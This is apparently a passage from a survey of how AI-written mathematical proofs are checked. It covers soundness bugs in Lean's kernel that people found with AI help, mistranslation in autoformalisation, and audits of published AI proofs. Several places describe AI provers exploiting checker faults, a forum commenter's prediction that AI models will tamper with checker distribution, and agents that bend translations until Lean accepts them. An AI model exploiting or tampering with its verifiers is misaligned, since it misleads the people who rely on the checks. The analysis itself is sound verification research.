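Competition problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours, and a model that can solve the original problem can usually also refute the altered version. Researchers often have no such solution, and a false conjecture may be very hard to refute. For example, Severi's claim that certain surfaces have at most 52 nodes stood for decades. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that BrokenMath, which stops at undergraduate level, may not reflect what happens in research. They found that spurious proofs are more common on harder problems, which suggests that the rate in research could be higher, but mathematicians may also lower it by giving a model more context and questioning its answers.

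BrokenArXiv comes closer to research, but the models it tested had no tools and could not discuss the problem with a mathematician. Its statements are also false only if the papers they are based on are correct, and those papers were only weeks or months old.

Both tests give the model a complete false statement at the start. In research, the false claim may be a lemma that the model introduces halfway through a long argument, like the faulty sentence in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof, and the main theorem may still be true. A classifier that checks only whether a model accepted a known false statement cannot find such a lemma, so someone has to check the argument itself.

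## Tests and failures of proof-checking software

A proof assistant checks every line of an argument by fixed rules, including any lemma a model introduced. But a soundness bug in its kernel can make it accept a proof of False, and almost every widely used proof assistant has had at least one such bug. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least five within a month, all found by people using AI models.

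### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture when the events described here began.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted them. So did a version, about a week out of date, of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described what followed in a post-mortem, and Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces much of it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan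 reduced Kumar's work to a short proof of False and reported the fault. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2.

Gopinathan's reduction was important because it produced a proof of False, which readers can reject without checking its steps, just as they can reject a proof that 1 = 2. They could not reject Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture that way, because the conjecture might really be false. The shorter file also left out everything about Collatz, which made it much easier to see the error that the kernel had failed to detect.

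The fault was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A list, for instance, is either empty or a shorter list with one more item. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as in a family tree that consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating an auxiliary type and checking that. Some types take arguments, called phantom parameters, that do not affect what their members contain. These arguments disappeared when the kernel generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked them. An expression in one of these arguments could therefore break the typing rules, go unnoticed and lead to a proof of False.

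De Moura called this an implementation bug, "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The rules of Lean's logic forbid such an expression, but the program failed to apply them. A user could not trigger the fault by typing the definition in the ordinary way, because the part of Lean that processes a user's text checks these arguments. The user had to send the definition straight to the kernel through metaprogramming, which is code that constructs Lean expressions. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the fault could defeat even comparator, the tool behind the strictest check in Lean's manual.

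Nanoda did check the arguments that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated fault. It did not verify the name of a compound object's type when checking expressions that extract one of the object's components. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof had an expression that the version of nanoda before the fix wrongly accepted, in the position that Lean's kernel never inspected. A third checker, lean4lean, would have been no safer, because its author had adapted its handling of inductive types from the official code and copied the kernel's fault.

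Kumar believed it was a coincidence that his proof relied on a nanoda fault that someone else had just reported, though he could not rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the discoveries came so close together because models had recently become able to make them.

### Other faults that AI models helped to find

Six days before the Collatz fix, version 4.32.1 repaired a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious program could use the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if it ran in the same process. Such a program already has more direct ways to interfere, so the fault gave attackers little new ability. Comparator was not vulnerable to it. The notes for a later Lean release likewise distinguish faults that disappear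 when a user exports the proof to a file and checks it elsewhere from faults that remain.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more faults, which he had found using the company's internal models. The fixes first appeared on 21 August in Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026).

One of them involved the kernel's test for equality. To check a proof, the kernel often has to test whether two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, are equal by computation. The test is reliable when it finds two expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize expressions that are equal. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal, even if it would have failed to match them directly. That conclusion was correct, but it meant that the same test could give different results at different times, depending on what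 the kernel had compared before. As a result, a specially constructed definition could make the kernel generate a type and a computation rule that did not fit together, which made it possible to derive False. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

Another fault was in how Lean's kernel applied its rule against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One person might prove that a prime number exists by giving 2, and another by giving 3. If a user could extract the number from each proof, it would follow that 2 = 3. To apply the rule, the kernel has to identify which expressions are statements. When it couldn't finish checking an expression, it treated the expression as not being a statement and skipped the rule, instead of rejecting the expression. Nanoda had the same fault. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not.

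The remaining fault was in Lean's memory management, not its logic. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. The 32-bit counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could force an overflow, corrupt the object and use the corrupted object to produce a proof of False.

| Fault | Found by | Fixed in | Protection from other checks |
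|---|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in stored definitions | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1 | Comparator was not vulnerable |
| Unchecked arguments in nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | 4.32.2 | An old nanoda accepted Kumar's proof because of its own fault; lean4lean shared Lean's fault |
| Equality test that depended on earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | 4.33.1 | Nanoda rejects both known exploits |
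| Missed boundary between proofs and data | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | 4.33.1 | Nanoda had the same fault; lean4lean probably did not |
| Overflowing memory counter | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | 4.33.1 | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime system were safe |

Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (September 2026) emphasise that Selsam's three faults need deliberately constructed input. The faults matter to people who check files from untrusted sources, not to mathematicians who check their own proofs. This is reassuring about existing libraries of mathematics, most of which people wrote without trying to exploit faults in the kernel, but less so about AI provers. A system that searches for any file the kernel accepts may find a fault without anyone intending an attack.

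The developers also added checks that can catch faults not yet identified. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a rule called a recursor, which lets users define functions and prove theorems by handling each way to build a member of the type. The kernel used to install this rule without checking it, but now tests whether the rule fits its own type. This test would catch the mismatch in the equality exploit even if a different fault produced it.

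### Contradictions without a kernel fault

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with a very long argument. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny Lean "proof" with the blue check marks that normally indicate success. Like Kempe's argument for the four colour theorem, it is an invalid proof of a true claim.

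Trail of Bits, a security company, found the fault while testing a method of code review with GPT-5.6. The mistake was in a function that extracts part of a string, not in the kernel. Many Lean functions have both a definition in Lean's logic, which people use to prove things about the function, and compiled code, which runs faster. For some inputs, the two versions of the string function gave different results, so a user could prove one result from the definition and get the other by running the code.

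These results contradict each other only if the user assumes that compiled code always agrees with the definition. Lean includes this assumption as an optional axiom because some proofs need calculations that would take the kernel too long. When Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem, this one appears along with the usual three, so anyone who checked the list would have seen that the Fermat proof depended on more than the kernel. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

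Lean did not always give this warning. In October 2023, members of the Lean community discussed a contradiction that someone had derived through compiled code, in a proof that appeared to use only ordinary calculation. After the fix, a proof of this kind had to declare an axiom.

The kernel also depends on other people's software. It uses the GMP library for arithmetic with large numbers, and versions before 6.3.0 contain errors that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August 2026. The developers updated the library and, by default, stopped the kernel from computing any number larger than 128 megabytes, which is over 300 million digits. Compilers can cause similar errors. On Hacker News, a programmer who wrote a solver for logical constraints recalled that a similar program, MiniSat, reported that a solvable problem had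 no solution because of a fault in the gcc compiler, which the programmer had not thought to suspect.

### Two checkers and one chosen file

A second checker protects well against accidental errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Suppose a mathematician makes an honest mistake, and each of two checkers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing it. If the checkers fail independently, both will miss it only once in 100 million cases. For the same reason, running a check again greatly reduces the risk from random hardware errors.

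But programs written by different people do not always fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Lean's checkers have also shared faults. Lean4lean contained a fault copied from the official kernel, and nanoda had a fault in its handling of proofs and data that matched one in the official kernel, although Bailey had written nanoda separately and in another language.

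Even two completely independent checkers give much less protection against a file that someone selected because it passes. A search that tries 100 million flawed proofs, each with an independent 1 in 100 million chance of getting past both checkers, has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. An AI model that can read the checkers' source code can look for faults directly, so the protection depends on whether each program contains a fault that the model can find. If the chance of that is one half for each program, the chance that both contain one is a quarter, far higher than 1 in 100 million.

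The attacker also has to combine the faults in a single file, and how hard this is depends on the faults. The Collatz fault made it easy because Lean's kernel ignored the contents of the unchecked position, so the file's author could put anything there, including something that would trigger a fault in nanoda. Selsam's fault in the equality test was harder to combine with a fault in nanoda. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from it, and nanoda rejected both.

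De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz file needed two distinct bugs to pass, but that users need current versions of both programs. This seems right, but current versions did not always help. Two weeks before Kumar published, nobody had fixed either bug, so the newest versions of both checkers would probably have accepted his proof. Frequent updates also carry the risk of installing a compromised checker. A commenter on Hacker News expected AI models to try to tamper with the checker's distribution, and thought such attempts would be much more common than soundness bugs.

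Using more checkers makes it even harder to get a false proof accepted, particularly if their developers do not copy from one another. Lean's presentation of June 2026 lists several independent kernels and a public site where anyone can submit another. Running them on the same files can also reveal bugs, because when two kernels disagree, at least one is wrong. This method would miss a fault that all the kernels share.

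Mathematicians have relied on several checkers for some of the largest AI-written proofs. De Moura told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had rechecked OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with programs they had written themselves. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that every available kernel accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026, and that one of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes with 80 threads. An accidental bug is very unlikely to produce such agreement, and a deliberate or selected exploit would need to work in all of those programs.

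### Small kernels and stored proofs

Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. His essay *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic, questions why Lean's kernel contains complicated code for inductive types. Isabelle's kernel has no such code. When an Isabelle user defines a type of lists or trees, a separate program builds it from simpler notions and proves its properties through the kernel. If that program has a bug, the kernel rejects the faulty step, so the definition fails but no false theorem is proved.

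This design would have stopped a fault like the one in Kumar's proof from leading to False. However, somebody has to write the program that constructs each type from simpler notions, and calculations are slower when the kernel has to justify every small step. Lean and Rocq users often want to run the functions they reason about, so their kernels can evaluate programs directly. One commenter on Hacker News called this a pragmatic choice that had become outdated, now that formalising mathematics is fast.

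Paulson also criticised Lean for storing complete proof terms, which he regarded as massive and unnecessary. Isabelle follows a tradition that began with LCF in the 1970s, in which the kernel performs each inference and then discards it. Mike Gordon, one of LCF's developers, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest. In a discussion on Brian Lovin's website, one reader objected that Paulson had misunderstood Lean, which does not unfold every definition and earlier theorem into one enormous object. A later proof refers to an earlier theorem by name, and the kernel does not need to examine that theorem's proof again.

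The main benefit of stored proofs is that other people can recheck them. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) presents this as a basic feature of the system, along with a small trusted kernel. After the Collatz fault, a user could run an exported proof through nanoda or a repaired kernel without repeating the original search. Isabelle users can rerun their source files in a new version, but this tests the proof with another version of the same program, and a checker by a different author needs a record it can read.

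On balance, the better arguments are Paulson's for keeping inductive types out of the kernel and de Moura's for recording every inference so that others can check it. A system could do both, although its records would be longer.

### Counting the bugs

Counts of known soundness bugs are hard to compare across proof assistants of different ages. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues estimated in 2020 that people had found about one a year. In one old example, a fast evaluator mixed up members of types that had hundreds of basic forms, so it treated two different things as equal. Lean 4, the current version of Lean, is much younger than Rocq, so people have had less time to find its faults. Broekhoff (2025) dates its official release to 2023 and mentions several extensions to its kernel.

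Isabelle's small kernel has not kept it free of bugs either. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that its rules for definitions had allowed a type and a constant to depend on each other. A user could use this to write something like the liar sentence and derive a contradiction. Every inference could be correct, because the problem was in the definitions the system accepted. Paulson acknowledged Isabelle's past bugs in his essay and added that "a new and monstrous bug" might turn up tomorrow.

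In March 2026, Tristan Stérin tested several checkers more directly by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for contradictions in them. The model proved seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that the Rocq search had better hints from experts, so the difference between Rocq and Lean's kernel partly reflects how well people directed the model.

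A high count is also difficult to interpret. One commenter on Hacker News was sceptical of comparing provers by their rates of reported soundness bugs, while another asserted that Lean had more than any other prover. Even if this is true, Lean is an unusually attractive target. Its editor extensions have more than 250,000 installations, and AI companies use it to check their models' mathematics. A program in which experts have found and repaired ten faults may be safer than one that nobody has examined. The counts also mix faults of different importance, since a mathematician might trigger one by accident but could trigger another only through a deliberate attack that needs 18 gigabytes of memory.

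These histories show that a small kernel with good developers can still be unsound for years. A checked proof is weaker evidence if its author had a reason to look for faults in the checker, or used a system that would exploit them without being asked. The speed of repairs also matters, but a fix made an hour after a report doesn't show how long someone could have exploited the fault without reporting it.

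Ruling out soundness bugs requires proving a theorem about the checker. Kumar worked on this with Arthan and other colleagues long before he published the Collatz file. Their paper, *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, proves that the inference rules of HOL Light's kernel are sound, including its rules for definitions, which an earlier proof by John Harrison had left out. It also presents a working kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software, and proves that this kernel follows those rules. Such a theorem covers every file anyone could submit, including files that an AI model selected from billions of attempts. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, its proof must use assumptions stronger than the logic it is about.

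A proof that a kernel is correct covers only the program that the theorem describes. Makarius Wenzel, who has maintained Isabelle for many years, pointed out that a fully proven kernel is still unreliable if users can reach into its memory through the surrounding programming language. The overflowing counter in Lean was a fault of this kind, because the kernel's rules were correct but an attacker could change the objects they applied to.

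## Whether a checked proof proves the claim it is said to prove

Even a kernel with no bugs, working from sound axioms, can seem to certify a falsehood, because it checks only the formal statement. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how an AI system might "refute" Fermat's Last Theorem in this way. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but people often state it for "natural numbers", and Lean counts zero as a natural number. Suppose the system translates the theorem as follows:

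For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean translation of Fermat's Last Theorem that omits the condition that a, b and c are positive is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A system can therefore prove its negation in a line or two of Lean, using only the standard axioms, and every independent checker will accept the proof. The proof shows only that the equation has solutions in which one of the numbers is zero, although it looks like a proof of an impossible claim, that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Adding the missing condition corrects the translation.

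### How formal statements go wrong

Lean's conventions can change what a familiar formula means. In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's library sets n/0 to 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) mentions similar conventions that make 2 − 3 equal 0 in the natural numbers and √−1 equal 0 in the real numbers.

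Conventions such as Lean's definition of 1/0 as 0 make some strange statements provable. In Lean, it is a theorem that some number has 0 as its reciprocal, because the reciprocal of 0 is defined to be 0. No number has this property in ordinary arithmetic, since 0 times any number is 0, not 1. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, because rules such as x × (1/x) = 1 apply only when x is not zero.

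A convention can also turn a true claim into a false one. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent translated into Lean the claim that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The claim assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. But Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts may disagree about whether a translation is faithful.

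A statement can also be trivially true because its hypotheses contradict each other. By the principle of explosion, anyone can prove any conclusion from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a collection of problems for testing AI provers. To make N the smallest period of a sequence, the translator wrote that no number below N is a period. But zero counts as a period, since shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No positive N can meet the condition, so a prover could "solve" the problem without addressing the intended question.

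Definitions can have the same effect. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) describe an early attempt in Isabelle to prove the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of primes. The definition of "prime" was so strict that no number satisfied it. The proof was valid, but any other statement about all primes would have been just as easy to prove.

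Such faults are common enough to affect the tests developers use to compare AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. They found nearly 400 faults that a machine could confirm, such as counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and unsound axioms. Many of the problems appear in several variants, so these figures don't give an error rate. The faults distort scores in both directions, since a contradictory hypothesis makes a problem easy to prove and a false statement makes it impossible.

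### A wrong statement and a different route

DeDeo and Duede set two conditions for a formal proof to correspond to a written one. The formal statement must adequately represent the written theorem, and the formal proof must track the steps of the written argument. If the formal statement is wrong, as in the Fermat example, the claim remains unproved. If the statement is right but the formal proof takes a different route, the formal proof establishes the claim, but nobody has checked the written argument.

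DeDeo and Duede illustrate the second case with a flawed proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M. The next step is "Therefore M is prime", which would contradict the assumption, since M is larger than N. But that step is invalid. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. It follows only that M has a prime factor larger than N, and a correct proof uses that instead. Lean can check a correct proof of the theorem, but that does not repair the flawed one.

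Many philosophers hold that a written proof is correct if a corresponding formal proof exists. DeDeo and Duede object that these philosophers rarely explain what "corresponding" means. Suppose mathematicians already trust a clumsy proof of a theorem and want to know whether an elegant new one also works. A formal proof that uses a different argument shows only that the theorem is true, which they already knew. They need one that follows the elegant argument. DeDeo and Duede suggest looking for a shared structure, a record of how somebody turned each written step into a formal one, and signs that one version helps to explain the other. They conclude that a formal proof gives good evidence for a written argument, but not certainty.

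This seems right, but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore how it was proved and concentrate on what it states.

### Differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, both as a written paper and as Lean files. An AI system produced the Lean files by autoformalisation, which means translating ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two versions and finds that they differ.

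Bastounis and colleagues first used a small example to show how such differences can arise. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of this, which wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

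The first example, from OpenAI's paper, is a lemma about reversing differentiation in a fixed direction. Given a smooth function F, the reverse operation produces a function whose derivative in that direction is F. The lemma bounds the derivatives of that function up to order m, using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean files is weaker because it needs the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

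The difference comes from how the two versions sum an infinite series. The paper uses terms that shrink like 1/k³, where k is the frequency of a wave. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result with terms that shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires the extra derivative. Because the waves vary in only two dimensions, terms that shrink like 1/k³ are enough to make the sum finite. The discrepancy therefore gives no reason to think the paper's bound is false.

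The other example comes from a proof that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and it does not imply the paper's bound. The Lean proof also divides up the calculation differently, which avoids a theorem the paper cites.

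In both examples, the formal proof takes a different route from the written one, but neither example shows that the formal statement of the main theorem is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof contains errors, and they conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other.

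That conclusion is sound, but the two discrepancies are less alarming than the paper's title might suggest. The Lean proof proves the main theorem using its own bounds. If one of the paper's bounds turned out to be false, the Lean version might be able to replace it, unless a later step in the paper needs the stronger bound.

Bastounis and colleagues also explain why such differences are likely. An AI system typically revises its translation until Lean accepts it. If the written argument has a gap, a faithful translation will fail, so the system can succeed only by departing from the argument. Even if the Lean proof were translated back into English, somebody would still have to check that translation and compare it with the original argument.

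### Why faithful translation can be harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also proved a theorem they summarise by saying that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one polynomial p, the textbook's author does the following.

1. Let n be the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
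2. Let r = 1/(n + 1).
3. Observe that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last line is trivial if n exists. But if the equation has a solution for every natural number, no such n exists, and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage in that case.

To do this reliably, the translator has to determine whether n exists. For a single value of n, deciding whether the equation has a solution is as hard as the halting problem. If the translator had a device that answered all such questions, it could test 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found n, but the search would never end if n does not exist. The theorem shows that even with this device, no program can give the right answer for every polynomial. Bastounis and colleagues added more layers of "for every" and "for some" to the definition of n, which produced questions that remain undecidable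 with increasingly powerful devices.

Lean might not catch the mistake. Let p be x₁ + x₂ − n, a simpler polynomial with two unknowns. Every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

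The theorem assumes a translator that always answers, either with a faithful translation or with a correct verdict that none exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that may say "I don't know". A translator could also add the condition "if n exists" to the statement, although this changes the author's text. A careful mathematician would probably do one or the other, since nobody has a general method for answering these questions.

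Like Turing's halting theorem, the result concerns an infinite family of cases. It therefore gives no estimate of how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary mathematics, and it does not explain the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof, which did not depend on any undecidable question.

### How often AI systems mistranslate statements

Zhang and colleagues measured how often mistranslations occur by asking AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each translation that compiled. A translation passed if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest systems, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

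The percentages in the table are out of all 227 statements. The last column includes only translations that the judges rejected and a further review confirmed as errors.

| System | Compiled | Passed by the AI judges | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2 | 57.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3 | 83.3 | 0.4 |
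| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0 | 83.3 | 1.3 |

The best evidence comes from the GPT-5.2 agent's translations, because three people reviewed every one that the judges had rejected. They confirmed errors in 54 of the 198 translations that compiled, or 27 per cent. The true share is probably a little higher, since an expert who checked 70 of the translations that had passed found errors in 3 more.

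Feedback from Lean caused many of these errors. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. The feedback was still useful overall, since it raised the number that passed from 45 to 127. But error messages help a model write valid Lean, and valid Lean can mistranslate the original statement. In one case, the agent had to write that a function takes every loop to a loop that can be shrunk to a point. It wrote only that some shrinkable loop exists, which is always true.

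The newest models did much better without any tools. However, AI models reviewed their rejected translations, and in an earlier test the same review had missed about one in six human-confirmed errors. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that passed. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. The last column therefore gives only a minimum for them, though it still suggests that error rates measured on older models are out of date.

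Other studies report error rates from zero to more than half. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that only about 43 per cent of the formal statements an AI system had proved were faithful to the original problem, an estimate based on 45 examples checked by one person. Many of the others were true but irrelevant. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a check of only seven successful translations, of which four were faithful. In *M2F* (2026), a translation system's developers had a human expert compare its textbook theorems with the originals, and the expert found nothing to correct. These figures are not directly comparable, because the systems, the difficulty of the texts and the reviewers' standards all differed.

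AI judges can also miss errors on a large scale. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in spring 2026 Meta announced the translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. According to Meta's paper, the project had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, reported that he could not find one of them without a fatal error.

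### What AI agents choose to work on

People who build a formal proof also make choices that affect how closely it follows a written one. They decide which intermediate results to state, which gaps to leave for later and when to replace an unhelpful definition. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) compares these choices with those of AI agents.

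Researchers replayed the histories of nine public Lean projects, with more than 6,000 recorded changes. Before each change, they gave an AI agent the project as it stood and asked it to "take the next step". They then compared the parts the agent edited with the parts people had edited. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

The agents mostly filled gaps marked with the placeholder "sorry". Definitions and theorems containing it accounted for 92 per cent of Claude's modifications, 80 per cent of Gemini's and 59 per cent of GPT-5.2's, but only 19 per cent of the human ones. People also revised earlier work far more often, removing 4,913 items from the projects, while the agents removed between 57 and 618. The agents tended to avoid the densely connected middle of a proof, which usually contains the intermediate results that carry its main idea.

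Filling a gap early can waste effort because the formal statement may still change. Depending on the agent, the people working on the project later wrote new formal statements for between 25 and 48 per cent of the unfinished items the agent had chosen to edit.

This study did not measure mistranslation. Its design partly explains the results, because "Take the next step" is a vague instruction and a marked gap is an obvious place to start. An agent with a detailed plan of the written proof might behave differently. The projects were also public before the models' release, so the models may have seen the later versions, and this would probably have made their choices look more human. Still, the study suggests that if agents choose their own steps, a formal proof may depart from the written argument even when its final statement is correct.

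### When the statement is easier to read than the proof

If the kernel and axioms are sound, a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true can skip the formal proof and check only the formal statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this means understanding whole numbers, addition, powers and a few logical symbols. Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem has 13 million lines. None of those lines can change what the statement means if the definitions it relies on are the expected ones.

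In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this difference to divide the work on an online platform for formal proofs. People check the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestone results, and AI agents can then add any number of intermediate results. A bad intermediate result may be useless, but it cannot make the main theorem false, because the kernel still checks the complete proof.

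The platform also helps people who cannot read Lean. An AI model that is not given the original text translates the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the two. In one example, the model's output included a note that the formal statement covered the case n = 0. Such a translation would probably reveal the zero in the Fermat example, but the model can make mistakes.

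The tool described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses an ordinary program to determine whether a theorem's proof depends on a "sorry", which marks an unfinished step. An AI model then judges whether the theorem matches the one in the paper it was translated from. The model may mislabel a poor translation as faithful, but it cannot make an unfinished proof look complete, because the program checks that separately.

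People often miss faults in a definition when they only read it, so they also test it on simple cases. A definition of "prime" should let them prove that 7 is prime and 8 is not. The faulty definition in Isabelle would have failed this test immediately. If a theorem has several hypotheses, one example that satisfies them all shows that they do not contradict each other. Sidharth Hariharan, a leader of a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres, told DeDeo and Duede that such testing usually catches mistakes but "is certainly not foolproof".

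A short statement takes more work to understand when it rests on many unfamiliar definitions. If a one-line theorem mentions an object that an AI agent built from 200 new definitions, a reader has to understand all 200. Even a familiar name may not have its usual meaning. Klowden and Tao mention that somebody could, in theory, subtly change a key definition in a standard library such as Mathlib, which would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

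Someone who wants to translate a whole textbook has to check the statement of every theorem in it, not just one. Meta's project produced about 45,000 separate definitions and theorems.

Checking a written argument against its formal version can take even more work. DeDeo and Duede compared the two versions of a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers and their sums. The written proof has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled results, while the Lean version has at least 910 definitions and results. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip most of these, but one who wants to know whether Lean has confirmed the written proof has to work out which of them correspond to the steps of that proof.

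## Audits of proofs published by AI developers

Even when a proof has a formal version, people still have to check the written argument, and many AI-written proofs have no formal version. OpenAI published several collections of such proofs in 2026, and mathematicians outside the company have checked parts of them. Both they and OpenAI found mistakes, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one wrong sign. It is harder to determine how often OpenAI's published proofs fail, because the company chose most of what it published.

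### First Proof

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes First Proof, a challenge in which eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research in February 2026. The organisers already had proofs of all ten, but experts still had to mark the attempts because an AI system may give a different argument from the one the organisers know.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days later, OpenAI judged from expert feedback that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several attempts were still under review.

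Outsiders chose the problems and OpenAI published an attempt at each, so this release allows a rough estimate of the error rate. If the five favoured proofs are correct, between one and five of the ten attempts were wrong. The model's typical attempt was probably worse than the published ones, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy and, for some problems, picked the best of a few attempts. The company acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

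Google DeepMind's system Aletheia did about as well, with a majority of the assessors accepting six of its solutions. A second batch of ten problems followed in June, and four AI teams attempted it, according to The Washington Post (2026). Researchers later collected 94 solutions to the twenty problems, of which 59 (63 per cent) were invalid. They assembled that set to test proof-checking software, so the percentage is not any one model's error rate.

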